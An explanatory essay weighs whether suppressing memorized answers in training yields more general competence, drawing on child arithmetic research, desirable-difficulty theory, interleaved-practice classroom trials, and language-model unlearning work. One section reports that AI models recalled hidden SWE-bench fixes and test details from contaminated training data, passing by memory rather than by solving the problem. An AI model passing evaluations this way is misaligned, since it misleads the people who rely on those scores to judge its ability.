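# Can deliberately removing memorized shortcuts during training produce more general competence?

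## Two ways to answer a problem: recalling and working out

A child who has just started multiplication can find 4 × 6 by adding sixes: 6, 12, 18, 24. A year later, the same child answers "24" from memory. The first method is working out, a series of steps that can also solve problems the child has never seen. The second is recall. Both give the right answer to 4 × 6, so a teacher can only tell them apart with a new problem. On 14 × 6, a child who can add sixes will eventually reach 84, while a child who has only memorized that 4 × 6 is 24 cannot answer.

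Recalling an answer is fast, and learners rely on it more as they practise. This is a problem when the practice is meant to teach them how to work answers out. One remedy is to prevent recall during training. Psychologists have tried versions of this with people, and machine-learning researchers have tried it with language models, the programs behind chatbots, which produce text by predicting it piece by piece. Researchers disagree about whether it makes learners better at new problems or only suppresses memorized answers temporarily.

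In children, the shift from working out answers to recalling them is easy to observe. Sherin and Fuson (2005), in *Multiplication Strategies and the Appropriation of Computational Resources*, interviewed third-graders before, during and after their multiplication lessons. Some children added repeatedly, some ran through a rehearsed count (4, 8, 12, 16, 20, 24), and some knew the product. *The Contribution of Numerical Magnitude Comparison and Phonological Processing* reports that children recall 60 to 90% of single-digit products by the end of second grade. The change can also be slower. In *Reduction but no shift in brain activation after arithmetic learning in children*, a training study, the share of recalled answers rose from 18.75% to 37.5%, and the children still worked out 60% of the problems afterwards.

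People mostly never switch from calculating the answers to larger problems to recalling them. Ganor-Stern (2018) explains in *Do Exact Calculation and Computation Estimation Reflect the Same Skills?* that there are so many two-digit products that no single one gets enough practice to leave a usable memory, so people keep calculating them into adulthood. They are not especially good at it. When Ganor-Stern gave students two-digit by two-digit multiplications on paper, college students got 62% right, the same as fifth-graders, though they took 18 seconds a problem and the children took 90.

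The two ways are harder to separate than 4 × 6 suggests. People often work out 14 × 6 by splitting it into 10 × 6 and 4 × 6, and someone who knows the tables will recall both. In *Automatic activation of the shared-digit network*, Sapir-Yogev and Ashkenazi (2025) had 32 undergraduates solve 106 problems of about this size. Answers were slower when the digits of the problem and its solution also appeared in many single-digit facts, which suggests that the memorized table comes to mind even when it isn't needed. The number of such facts explained a further 37% of the variation in response times beyond what problem size explained, or 14% without the easy multiples of 10 and 11. Stored facts apparently both help with calculation and slow it down. Sherin and Fuson go further, arguing that as children become expert, their knowledge of particular numbers merges until it no longer makes sense to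 ask which strategy a child used.

### A language model that has seen the test

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the same difficulty in machines. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects, most of them bug reports. A model gets the report and the code, writes a fix, and passes if the fix satisfies tests the model cannot see. The reports and the human-written fixes are public, and some had ended up in the models' training data, which researchers call contamination.

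OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem over 15 turns to find out how much they had memorized. Given a fragment of one report, GPT-5.2 produced the actual fix, including the method and the new condition inside it. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from another fix word for word. Gemini 3 Flash recalled a problem from its identification code alone.

The models could still have worked out the fixes. A pass on a contaminated problem, like a correct answer to 4 × 6, can come from either recalling or working out. In one case, though, working out is unlikely. The hidden tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the problem description did not ask for. GPT-5.2 mentioned the parameter in its chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before its final answer), along with roughly which release of the software introduced it. To tell the two routes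 apart in general, a tester needs the equivalent of 14 × 6, a bug whose fix appeared nowhere in the training data.

The recited fix and the remembered "24" are both memorized shortcuts. A memorized shortcut is a stored link from a particular problem, or from a surface cue in it, to its answer, which gives the answer without using the method the practice is meant to teach. Whether a remembered fact is a shortcut therefore depends on the lesson. Recalling "4 × 6 = 24" is a shortcut in a lesson on what multiplication means, but a legitimate step in a lesson on 14 × 6.

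Researchers can measure how much a model's answer depends on having seen the example in training. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) describes a memorization score, which is the chance that a model trained on an example gives its label, minus the chance that a model trained without it does. Suppose a photograph of a cat is mislabeled "chair". If 95% of the models trained on it answer "chair" and 2% of the others do, the score is 0.93. A correctly labeled, ordinary photograph of a cat scores close to zero, because a model can classify it correctly without having trained on it.

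### Performance, learning and transfer

Psychologists distinguish performance from learning. In *Learning Versus Performance*, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) define performance as what a teacher can measure during or just after practice, and learning as the relatively permanent changes that support later retention and transfer. They review cases in which people learned a lot without visibly performing better, and others in which they performed better but learned little. Sometimes the practice conditions that cause the most errors also produce the most learning. A condition that lowers scores during practice but improves later retention or transfer is called a desirable difficulty, and the hope is that blocking recall will be one.

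Machine learning researchers make almost the same distinction. Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish training, which reduces a model's errors on a finite set of examples, from learning, which reduces its expected errors on the whole range of cases the examples came from. Training can succeed without learning, as in grokking, where a network fits its training examples perfectly but begins to do well on other examples only after much more training.

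Transfer means better performance on problems that differ from the practised ones, and it comes in degrees. The National Research Council's *How People Learn* (2000) describes near transfer as going from one school task to a highly similar one, and far transfer as going from school subjects to settings outside school. Going from 4 × 6 to 14 × 6 is near transfer, while using the same method to check a builder's estimate is farther. Researchers have disagreed for about a century about how much far transfer happens, and *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002) attributes much of the confusion to studies that compare unlike things. It lists nine dimensions along which transfer can vary and argues that no single number can capture the size of the effect. Anyone claiming that some training produces "more general competence" therefore needs to specify how different the new problems were.

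### How a language model learns and unlearns

A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Pretraining sets most of them. The training program cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program then adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable, and repeats this an enormous number of times. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process for one openly published family of models, which trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text and then another 100 billion chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge. For the larger model, this training and a short stage on long documents took about 47 of the project's 56 days.

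A model can make "24" more probable after "4 × 6 =" by storing the line or by learning a procedure for multiplying. Either lowers its error, so pretraining does not favour working out the answer for its own sake.

Later stages train the pretrained model to solve problems on request. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the team first trained the model to imitate worked answers, then trained it to prefer better responses over worse ones, and finally used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. In RLVR, the model writes one or more attempts at a problem with a checkable answer. A program checks each attempt, for example by comparing a mathematical result with the known answer or by running tests on code, as *DéjàQ* (2026) describes. The training then adjusts the weights to make passing attempts more likely.

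In a review of the year, quoted by Willison (2025), the researcher Andrej Karpathy called RLVR the new major stage of training and credited it with strategies that look like reasoning, such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations. But the checker tests only the final answer, and *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains that the usual scheme gives every token of a response the same reward. An attempt that derives the answer therefore gets the same reward as one that rambles and then states a memorized answer.

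Unlearning is further training meant to make a model lose specified knowledge. The researcher chooses a "forget set" of examples. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses the pretraining step on those examples, making the model less likely to produce their text. Used alone, this can wreck the model's other abilities, so researchers often combine it with ordinary training on material the model should keep, according to *SoK*, a survey of the field (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025).

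In *Position*, a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", Yoon, Jun and No (2026) want to reserve it for the stricter goal of producing a model that is indistinguishable from one retrained without the forget set, the examples to be removed. A model that meets this standard can still answer a forgotten example correctly, because the retrained model might too, just as a child who never memorized 4 × 6 can find the answer by adding four sixes. Triantafillou and colleagues call this goal "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for removing everything that the examples stand for. The distinction matters a lot here because removing a shortcut should erase the learner's stored answer to 4 × 6 but not the ability to multiply.

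### Four things that "removing a shortcut" can mean

In the strongest sense, removing a stored answer means deleting it, so that getting it back is as hard as learning it for the first time. Deletion can do damage when the unwanted item shares storage with something useful. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) examines small networks that represent two features, A and B, as opposite directions along one axis. Removing the axis to get rid of B also removes A.

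Suppression makes a network less likely to output what it has learned, whether or not it still stores that knowledge. In the same networks, an adjustment at the output can suppress B while leaving A intact, and resetting one number restores B. Something similar may be possible in language models. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues mathematically that the part of a model that turns internal states into words can become insensitive to a fact while the internal states still carry it. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), a model that had undergone unlearning rarely produced the usual form of answer to questions such as who was born in Kuwait City on a certain date. But when the experimenters supplied the opening words of the answer, without the name, the model filled in the right name about 90% of the time.

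A teacher can temporarily block a child's use of a memorized multiplication fact, for instance by insisting that the child write out the sixes before answering, but cannot delete the fact. The equivalent for a model is a filter on its output. Yoon and colleagues point out that such filters leave the weights unchanged, so recall is available again once the filter is off. Any lasting benefit must therefore come from what the learner practised while the block was in place.

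Another option is to leave memory alone and change the tasks so that it stops helping. A teacher who sets new two-digit problems every day does this with almost no extra effort because, as Ganor-Stern explains, no problem recurs often enough to be memorized. OpenAI now favours privately written problems for testing models for similar reasons.

### Was skill gained, and is the knowledge gone?

Answering the title question requires separate tests of whether the learner gained skill and whether the memorized knowledge is gone. To test for a gain in skill, an experimenter gives new problems to the learner and to a comparable learner who had the same amount of ordinary practice. Asking for the old answer is not enough to show that the knowledge is gone.

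A learner can know something without showing it, as in a 1930 maze experiment that Soderstrom and Bjork recount. Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik put rats in a maze every day for 17 days. One group found no food there until day 11, and until then made as many errors as rats that never found any. Once the food appeared, their errors fell at once to about the level of rats that had found food from the start. They had already learned the maze but had no reason to show it. Psychologists distinguish what is available in memory from what is accessible at a given moment, and early learning theorists took the speed of relearning as a sign of what was available. A relearning test applies that idea by briefly retraining the learner and comparing how fast it recovers the knowledge with how fast a learner who never had it learns.

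Two yes-or-no questions give four outcomes. The cases in the table's upper row are invented. The lower row uses the mislabelled cat and the model that filled in the author's name.

| | The knowledge is still there | The knowledge is gone |
|---|---|---|
| **Skill gained** | After a term of writing out the sums, a pupil solves 14 × 6 more reliably than classmates and can still say "24" at once for 4 × 6. | A coding model gets better at bugs it has never met. It has to work out the old test problem afresh, and relearns the stored fix no faster than a model that never saw it. |
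| **No skill gained** | A model no longer answers a question about an author, but gives the name when someone supplies the start of the answer (*Rethinking Benign Relearning*). | A model retrained without the mislabelled cat no longer calls it a chair, and classifies other pictures as it did before (Triantafillou and colleagues). |

You can't place a learner in this table by its accuracy on the old problem alone. The pupil and the coding model both get the problem right, but only one still has the stored answer. Both models in the lower row fail to give the old answer, though one of them still has it. Yet many unlearning benchmarks count failure on the forgotten questions as success. Yoon and colleagues object that a model could do well on that measure by refusing to answer.

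## Three views: suppression builds skill, hides knowledge, or removes what skill is made of

Researchers disagree about what happens when a teacher or a training program stops a learner from recalling answers. Some expect the learner to get better at working things out, because recall was getting in the way. Others expect the learner to switch methods while the old answer stays in memory. Still others think skill consists largely of memories, so removing memories also removes some of the skill.

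Few of these people were arguing with each other. The psychologists wrote about students and the machine-learning researchers about networks, often for other purposes, so applying their arguments to blocked recall sometimes requires an extra inference.

### Suppression builds skill

The psychological case starts from the "new theory of disuse", which Robert and Elizabeth Bjork published in 1992. According to the Bjork Lab's *Research* page, the theory gives every memory a storage strength, which is how well a person has learned it, and a retrieval strength, which is how easily the person can recall it right now. Your own address has plenty of both after you have lived there for several years. The address of a friend you visited for the first time this afternoon has high retrieval strength but little storage strength, so you will probably forget it in a few days. Your childhood address may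 have high storage strength but little retrieval strength, so that you can't recall it but would relearn it very quickly if someone read it to you.

Two rules connect the strengths. When a person studies something again, its retrieval strength rises more if its storage strength is high, which is why the childhood address comes back so fast. But its storage strength rises less if its retrieval strength is already high. This second rule gives a reason to block recall, because a child who says "24" the moment 4 × 6 appears learns very little by saying it again.

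Little and Bjork (2026), in *A Special Issue Introduction*, argue that the rule holds because people think more deeply about an item they can't readily recall, which leaves a more durable memory. On this account, waiting between study sessions helps only because it usually makes the material harder to recall. The Bjork Lab describes an experiment by Kornell, Bjork and Cheung that separated the effect of delay from that of difficulty. Participants read passages about several regions of the world and then restudied some of the earlier ones, either immediately or after a delay. The later passages interfered with the earlier ones, so the earlier ones were harder to recall immediately than after a delay. Restudying immediately helped more, the reverse of the usual result.

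All of this concerns memory for the practised item. Taken literally, the theory predicts that a child will remember "24" better, but makes no prediction about 14 × 6. To explain general skill, the theory has to be applied to the method. A child also has to remember how to add sixes, and a child who always recalls the product stops practising that method. If the teacher blocks recall of the product, the child has to retrieve the method instead, and since the method has become hard to retrieve, each use should strengthen it a lot. The Bjork Lab similarly suggests that mixed practice helps learners find general rules by making them retrieve strategies repeatedly. Extending the theory this way is reasonable, but only tests on new problems can support it.

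According to the theory, learning is greatest when access is low, provided the learner still succeeds. Little and Bjork note that novices in sports and motor skills sometimes learn more from practising one thing at a time, while more advanced learners often do better with a mixture. Forbidding a child to say "24" won't help if the child has never learned to add sixes.

The best-known version of this view for language models is Andrej Karpathy's "cognitive core". In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy argued that pretraining does two unrelated things. It fills a network with knowledge, and it builds procedures, such as those for picking up a pattern from examples in a prompt. Karpathy thinks the knowledge is "probably holding back the neural networks overall" because they rely on it too much. He wants researchers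 to find ways to remove some of it and keep a core that can solve problems and look up facts.

One of Karpathy's reasons is that models do badly when a task departs from what is common on the internet. He had met this problem while writing nanochat, a minimal ChatGPT-like system of about 8,000 lines. According to Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Karpathy had written his own version of a standard component for coordinating processors, and the models kept trying to put the standard one back. This is close to a memorized shortcut, because the code looked like code the models had seen many times and they supplied the usual next piece.

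Karpathy also notes that a model can recite a string of random characters after training on it once or twice, which no person could do after one reading. He considers this human weakness an advantage because "it forces you to only learn the generalizable components". He also thinks memorization wastes space, because most pretraining text is junk such as stock tickers, and a large model uses most of its capacity to compress it. He guesses that about a billion weights could hold a good cognitive core, compared with roughly a trillion in the leading models of the time.

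When Patel asked why the core couldn't be even smaller, Karpathy conceded that a model needs some basic knowledge, because one that had to look everything up couldn't think in its head. So he would keep a general education and remove the esoteric facts. He didn't say which facts count as esoteric, and he offered no experiment in which a model reasoned better after losing knowledge.

Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go*, explain how memorization could keep a model from learning to reason. Most text on the internet gives results without the steps behind them, such as "2 × 5 = 10", so a model can predict it from memorized products or superficial regularities. A model trained on "2 × 5 = 5 + 5 = 10" is more likely to learn the procedure. Han and colleagues think that pretraining on bare results produces reasoning that works only in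 familiar wording. For example, many models told to write Python code in which list indices start at 1 still count from 0, as Python normally does, although they have seen other languages that count from 1.

To test this, Han and colleagues gave six models simple tasks in two obscure programming languages, one with only eight commands and another, Befunge, where code runs in different directions across a grid. The prompts included the full rules and some examples. The models averaged about 12% in the first language and 29% in Befunge, and none of them wrote a correct factorial program, which is easy in Python. OpenAI's o1, the only one trained extensively with reinforcement learning on reasoning, did far better than the rest at some tasks. Given one example, it printed two-letter words correctly 71% of the time in the eight-command language, while no other model got above 3%. But it sorted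 five items correctly only 1% of the time.

I wouldn't put much weight on these scores today, since all six models date from 2024 and current ones are far stronger.

A low score could also just mean that a model had too little practice in the new language. A smaller experiment in the same work bears more directly on suppression. Han and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen 1.5B, to pick out which of four vectors is at right angles to a given one. Before training, it got 89% of the test problems right. After training on questions paired with bare answers and then with reinforcement learning, it got 100% of the training problems right but only 80% of the test problems. With reinforcement learning alone, it got 94% of the training problems and 93% of the test problems right.

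Han and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's habit of answering directly, which it learned by imitating bare answers. In the later stage, it therefore wrote no intermediate steps for the reward to strengthen. They found something similar in Go, played on a small board. A program that learned only by reward won 66% of its games against one that had first imitated expert players, and 92% when a penalty kept the imitator closer to its early habits. They concede that without the penalty and with unlimited training, the two programs might end up equally good.

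Their remedy is to build reasoning and knowledge separately. A model would first learn to reason through reinforcement learning on small artificial tasks, then learn to read from and write to an external memory with only a little text in its context at a time.

Engineers have since built parts of such a system. *Co-LMLM* (2026) describes models that learn during pretraining to fetch and copy facts from a database instead of memorizing them. These models are more factually accurate than ordinary ones and do about as well on tests of language understanding. *HRM-Text* (2026) reports strong results in mathematics from a compact model trained on only 40 billion unique tokens, with fairly little material meant to teach facts. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) moves rare facts into a separate bank of weights, but acknowledges that there is little evidence on whether knowledge can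 be separated from reasoning.

These systems suggest that a model can store fewer facts without reasoning much worse. Karpathy goes further and expects a model with less knowledge to reason better. *HRM-Text* can't show whether he is right, because its model also differs from ordinary ones in design and training material. *Co-LMLM* reports only that language understanding held steady.

### Suppression hides knowledge

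Training that penalizes an answer can change the weights in any way that makes the model less likely to output it, and erasing the answer is only one such way. The model may still store both the answer and the method for working it out, but use the method more often because recall is penalized.

A change of this kind can raise scores on new problems even if the model gets no better at reasoning. Suppose a model solves 80% of new problems when it reasons through them, but only 30% when it recalls the answer to a similar problem. If it uses each method half the time, it scores 55%. If penalizing recall makes it reason through 90% of the problems, its score rises to 75%, although it still solves only 80% of the problems it reasons through. If it goes back to recalling answers half the time, its score drops back to 55%.

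The improvement would still be useful to anyone who relies on the model. But it could not raise accuracy above 80%, which the original model could have reached if prompted to work out every problem. Comparing the two models on problems where both work out the answer could help distinguish a change of habit from a gain in skill. If suppression builds skill, the model trained with it should get more than 80% of those problems right.

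People also lose access to memories that they still have. Anderson, Bjork and Bjork (1994) showed that recalling one item can make related items harder to recall. In the Bjork Lab's example, a person who practises completing "FRUIT: OR____" with "orange" later has more trouble recalling "banana". "Mango" is unaffected because it comes to mind too weakly to compete with "orange". Even a failed attempt at recall has this effect, so a cue that fits no fruit, such as "FRUIT: WO____", also makes "banana" harder to recall. But the person hasn't lost "banana" permanently. Items made less accessible in this way benefit more from restudy than items that weren't.

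The new theory of disuse treats all forgetting like this. Matuschak, in *Loss of retrieval strength may be a function of competition*, quotes the Bjorks' 1992 chapter, which attributes the loss of access to "the learning and practice of other items" rather than to time itself. Matuschak adds that the chapter offers no evidence for this. If the claim is right, a child who spends a month adding sixes might become slower to say "24", and a few minutes with flashcards would bring the answer back. This example goes somewhat beyond the experiments, in which facts competed with other facts, not with a procedure. Still, the theory behind the first view also predicts that suppressed answers stay in storage. Relearning tests can check whether the same is true of language models.

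An answer can also survive because the trainer tried to remove too little. In April 2026, Triantafillou and colleagues proposed a useful distinction between "untraining" and "unlearning". Untraining aims to match a model that has never seen the forget set, while unlearning aims to match one that has never seen any example of the concept or behaviour that the forget set illustrates.

Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a model that classifies shapes. The forget set contains two circles and a star. After perfect untraining, the model still gets the two circles right because it trained on many other circles, but it gets the star wrong because it trained on few other stars. After perfect unlearning, it gets every circle and every star wrong.

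The effect of untraining an example therefore depends on how much the model's other answers depend on it. Untraining an ordinary example that the model could have predicted anyway makes no difference. If the model memorized the example in isolation, it loses only that example. If other answers depend on the example, they get worse too. Someone who wants to remove the shortcut from 4 × 6 to "24" hopes that the model stored it in isolation. If the model also uses the stored product to solve 14 × 6, removing the shortcut will make it worse at that problem too.

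Common unlearning methods can remove too little or too much. Methods based on gradient ascent make a particular piece of text less likely, which makes other text more likely. Triantafillou and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues in which much of the probability shifted to paraphrases, so the model stopped producing the target sentence but still gave the unwanted information in other words. Similarly, a model that no longer answers "24" might answer "two dozen". In another case they cite, a model that had unlearned instructions for theft also became less able to give instructions for making a bomb. That may be welcome for safety, but if removing a few memorized products had a similarly broad effect, the model would become worse at multiplication.

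The distinction is about how much to remove. Triantafillou and colleagues deliberately leave aside whether a method deletes knowledge or only suppresses it, so a trainer has to check that separately.

### Skill rests on memory

Kirschner, Sweller and Clark (2006), in *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work*, define learning as a change in long-term memory. They base their case against teaching methods that leave students to discover principles for themselves on the limits of working memory, which holds whatever a person is thinking about. It can hold about seven new items, or perhaps only four, and can process perhaps two or three at once. People forget almost all of these items within 30 seconds unless they rehearse them.

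These limits apply only to new material. People can recall large amounts of well-learned material from long-term memory without running into them. A child who knows that 4 × 6 is 24 can treat it as one item while working on 14 × 6, whereas a child who has to add up sixes must keep the running total in mind along with the rest of the problem.

Searching for a solution also uses up working memory, and Kirschner and colleagues argue that this leaves none for learning during the search. A student can search for a long time, even successfully, and remember little about how the problem works. This argument from cognitive load opposes the idea that struggle is good for learners. In a reply to their critics, Sweller, Kirschner and Clark add that making students find a solution always gives them less guidance than showing it to them.

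They recommend worked examples, which are problems with the solution written out. A column in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, describes the typical experiment. One group solves eight practice problems while another reads the same problems with their solutions, which takes a fifth of the time. Both groups then get new problems, and the readers solve them in half the time with fewer errors. This is transfer, so it challenges the view that giving people the answers makes them worse at solving problems.

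But a worked example shows the method as well as the answer, while the shortcut a teacher wants to block leaves the method out. Han and colleagues, who want to separate knowledge from reasoning, also prefer training text with the steps written out. The argument from cognitive load is therefore strong against making beginners find a method unaided, but weaker against stopping someone who already has a method from skipping it. Kirschner and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage of guidance starts to shrink once learners know enough to guide themselves.

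Their other main evidence comes from chess. Experts who glance at a position from a real game can reproduce it far better than novices can, but they lose this advantage when the pieces are placed at random. This means the advantage comes from the many patterns they have stored from real games, not just from better memory in general. Kirschner and colleagues believe that experts know what to do by recognizing these patterns. They even say that differences in what people have stored fully explain skill at solving problems. The experiment doesn't establish that, because years of play could improve both memory for positions and the ability to think ahead. But it does make it hard to believe that experts could play as well without the patterns.

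Mowshowitz makes a similar objection to the cognitive core. He accepts that carrying extra knowledge takes computing power, but doubts that it interferes with thinking, and suspects that when it seems to, someone has trained or used the model badly. He says that a version of himself that was just as clever but knew far less would "effectively be kind of dumb". He predicts that Karpathy's hypothesis will prove wrong. Like Karpathy, he bases this on judgement and doesn't cite an experiment.

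The most precise argument for memorization is mathematical. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) tried to explain why the best image classifiers fit nearly all of their training examples, including odd and mislabelled ones. Textbook theory treated this as a fault. The explanation starts from the fact that most datasets have a long tail, in which a few kinds of thing are common and a great many are rare. In a collection of bird photographs, some species and poses will appear only once.

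Suppose a learner trains on 1,000 bird photographs, and 100 of them each show a kind of bird that appears in no other photograph in the set. Half of these kinds each make up one in a thousand of all bird photographs, and the other half are so rare that they will almost never appear again. If the learner memorizes all 100 labels, it can recognize the 50 more common kinds, which together make up 5% of new photographs. The other 50 labels are useless, but the learner can't tell from a single photograph whether a kind will recur, so it can recognize that 5% only by memorizing the useless labels too.

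Feldman's theorem generalizes this. A learner's expected error is at least the lowest error any learner could achieve, plus a penalty, τ₁, for every once-seen training example the learner fails to fit. This penalty is in effect the average frequency of the kinds that appeared exactly once, which is 0.5/1,000 in the bird example.

Feldman also calculates the loss from not memorizing for a standard long-tailed distribution, in which the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training examples, about 17% of the examples are the only ones of their kind. The penalty for each of them is about 0.47/50,000, so the total is about 8% (17% × 0.47). A learner choosing among ten labels would guess a tenth of these cases correctly anyway, so the loss is about 7 percentage points. The best possible learner has an error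 rate of about 15% here, so one that doesn't memorize has an error rate of about 22%.

There is some evidence that real networks behave this way. Feldman cites models trained under a privacy guarantee that prevents them from memorizing individual labels. They got 82.7% right on photographs of house numbers, compared with 92.8% without the guarantee, and 98% on handwritten digits, compared with 99.2%. The comparison is loose because training for privacy also changes other things. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), by Feldman and Zhang, tested whether the theory holds for modern networks. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), their experiments supported the theory for images, and later work supported it for language. Memorizing labels can also make a model worse when many of them are wrong, according to the same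 survey.

The theorem applies only where a learner can't predict the label of a rare example from the rest of the data. No rule gives the name of an unfamiliar bird, but someone who has learned to multiply can work out a product they have never seen. Feldman's argument is therefore a reason to memorize exceptions and isolated facts, but not the answers to problems that a method can solve. He also assumes that the test cases come from the same population as the training examples.

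Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, take the argument closer to transfer by proving, for a simple linear model, that a learner can memorize features that each appeared only once and then handle combinations of them that never appeared. They also trained neural networks to add the values of three handwritten symbols, some of which came from unfamiliar alphabets and each appeared exactly once in training. Networks that had memorized these rare symbols could add new combinations containing two of them. The networks did much worse when a strong penalty on large weights prevented memorization.

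Here, blocking memory hurt performance on new problems. However, the networks had memorized components rather than answers to whole problems, and memory helped only if the network read each symbol separately before adding. Networks that read all three symbols at once did much worse. Similarly, a child who splits 14 × 6 into 10 × 6 and 4 × 6 can use a memorized product because the child also knows how to combine it with another. A trainer suppressing shortcuts would have to leave such components alone, but nobody has a list of which of a language model's memories are components.

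### Where the views part

The views first conflict over mixed practice, which makes every method harder to recall. The Bjorks' theory predicts lower scores during practice but better learning afterwards, while the cognitive load argument predicts that beginners will be overloaded. The views also conflict over whether people learn more by producing an answer or by studying one. Experiments on both questions change several things at once, so a more direct test is to prevent recall altogether and see whether the method gets stronger.

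For language models, the first question is whether reinforcement learning rewards recalled answers. If it does, making a model unlearn the answers during training might direct the reward towards reasoning. The dispute is then whether a higher score means the model has learned a better method or only uses an old one more often. Cutting memorized material out of the weights is a harder test for Karpathy's proposal. If skill depends on that material, removing it should also remove something useful, as happened with arithmetic in some experiments. Suppression might also be unnecessary if new problems are enough to make a learner work things out. The views also differ on whether suppressed knowledge returns, and on what happens to the skill if it does.

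Some of these views can be true together. Suppression can build skill and also leave the old answer in storage, as one would expect from the Bjorks' theory. These two views conflict only if someone claims that the whole improvement is a change of habit. The view that suppression hides knowledge also fits well with the view that skill rests on memory, since a learner who still has the memories can keep using them where they help.

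The view that suppression builds skill is harder to combine with the view that skill rests on memory. Both can be true if the trainer suppresses only the answers to whole problems, keeps the facts and patterns used to solve them, and starts only after the learner has a method. Karpathy wants to keep a basic education, which partly meets these conditions. But he still expects a model to think better without most of what it knows, whereas Mowshowitz expects it to think worse.

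## Does mixed practice help people solve new problems?

Most mathematics assignments give students one kind of problem at a time, which psychologists call blocked practice. A lesson on the quadratic formula, for example, usually ends with a page of problems that all need it. Students then know which method to use before they read each problem, as Rohrer, Dedrick and Burgess (2014) point out in *The Benefit of Interleaved Mathematics Practice*. In interleaved practice, the teacher mixes several kinds of problem, so students have to work out which method to use from the problem itself.

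Take three-digit subtraction, which Nemeth, Werker and colleagues (2019) studied in *Interleaved Learning in Elementary School Mathematics*. If the second number is just below a round hundred, it is quick to round up and correct: 547 − 399 becomes 547 − 400 = 147, plus 1, which is 148. If the two numbers are close together, it is quicker to count up: from 449 to 452 is 3. A teacher could set six such problems in either order:

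| | Blocked | Interleaved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 547 − 399 (round) | 547 − 399 (round) |
| 2 | 623 − 298 (round) | 452 − 449 (count up) |
| 3 | 845 − 597 (round) | 731 − 726 (count up) |
| 4 | 452 − 449 (count up) | 623 − 298 (round) |
| 5 | 731 − 726 (count up) | 864 − 858 (count up) |
| 6 | 864 − 858 (count up) | 845 − 597 (round) |

Pupils with the blocked list can round the second and third numbers just because they rounded the first, while those with the interleaved list have to look at the numbers every time.

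The shortcut here is milder than remembering an answer such as "24", because pupils can tell which method to use from a problem's place on the page but still have to do the subtraction. Interleaving removes that cue without making pupils forget anything. It therefore tests only part of the idea behind blocking recall, namely that learners get better at a step when they can no longer skip it.

Nemeth and colleagues tested whether interleaved lessons make pupils better at choosing a method. They randomly split 12 German third-grade classes, with 236 children, into two groups and taught both the same subtraction methods over 14 lessons. Once children learn the written column method, they usually apply it to everything. The interleaved group used it less than the blocked group, used rounding and counting up more often, and was better at matching all three methods to suitable problems. But some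 of the benefit may have come from comparing methods, which the interleaved lessons prompted children to do. The blocked lessons prompted them to ask only whether one method suited a problem.

### Trials in mathematics classrooms

Rohrer, Dedrick and Burgess gave 140 seventh-graders nine weeks of practice, with some topics mixed together and others practised one at a time. On an unannounced test two weeks later, the students averaged 72% on the mixed topics and 38% on the others.

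Rohrer, Dedrick, Hartwig and Cheung followed this with a much larger trial, published in 2020. They randomly assigned 54 seventh-grade classes to mostly interleaved or mostly blocked assignments for about four months. Both groups did the same problems, and after each assignment the teachers showed the solutions and had students correct their mistakes. All the students then did a review assignment and took an unannounced test a month later. The interleaved classes scored 61% and the blocked classes 38%, according to IES, the research agency of the US Department of Education. The difference of 0.83 standard deviations puts the average student in the interleaved group ahead of about 80% of the blocked group. The agency's review service, the What Works Clearinghouse, counts 787 students and rates the trial as meeting its standards without reservations (*A Randomized Controlled Trial of Interleaved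 Mathematics Practice*, 2020).

A replication has so far found a much smaller benefit. *Scaling Interleaved Mathematics Practice* (Matlen, 2026) reports preliminary results from 813 sixth- and seventh-graders in eight US school districts, who practised on a digital platform. Four weeks after the last assignment, the interleaved group was ahead by 0.18 standard deviations, just short of statistical significance. One of the three planned groups of students has yet to be added. The replication ran for a full year, compared with half a year in the original study, so the smaller effect is probably not due to too little practice.

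In *A Year of Desirable Difficulties*, Kremer, Gray-Lobe and colleagues (2023) raise a different doubt, about how long the benefit lasts. They randomly assigned 62 low-cost private schools in Nigeria to blocked or interleaved practice in fifth-grade mathematics, and analysed the results of 687 pupils. In both groups, the teacher solved examples on the board and then set problems. In the blocked classes, every problem used the method just shown, while in the interleaved classes roughly half came from other recent lessons.

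On end-of-term tests, the interleaved classes were ahead by 0.28 standard deviations. Pupils who started one standard deviation below average gained 0.54, compared with 0.16 for those who started one standard deviation above it. But on a test of the whole year's material, the average gain was only 0.03. That estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could be anything from a loss of 0.28 to a gain of 0.34. Still, Kremer and colleagues calculated that gains this large each term should have produced a lead of about 0.24 by the end of the year. Near the top of the distribution, the interleaved classes scored lower than the blocked ones.

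The interleaved pupils may have forgotten what they had gained, or the blocked classes may have caught up. Kremer and colleagues think catching up is more likely, partly because the blocked classes did better on the year-end test than on the tests of the second and third terms. Pupils took up to eight tests before the final one, and since a test usually mixes problem types, these gave the blocked classes some interleaved practice too. If this explanation is right, interleaving helped pupils learn sooner but didn't increase how much they had learned by the end of the year.

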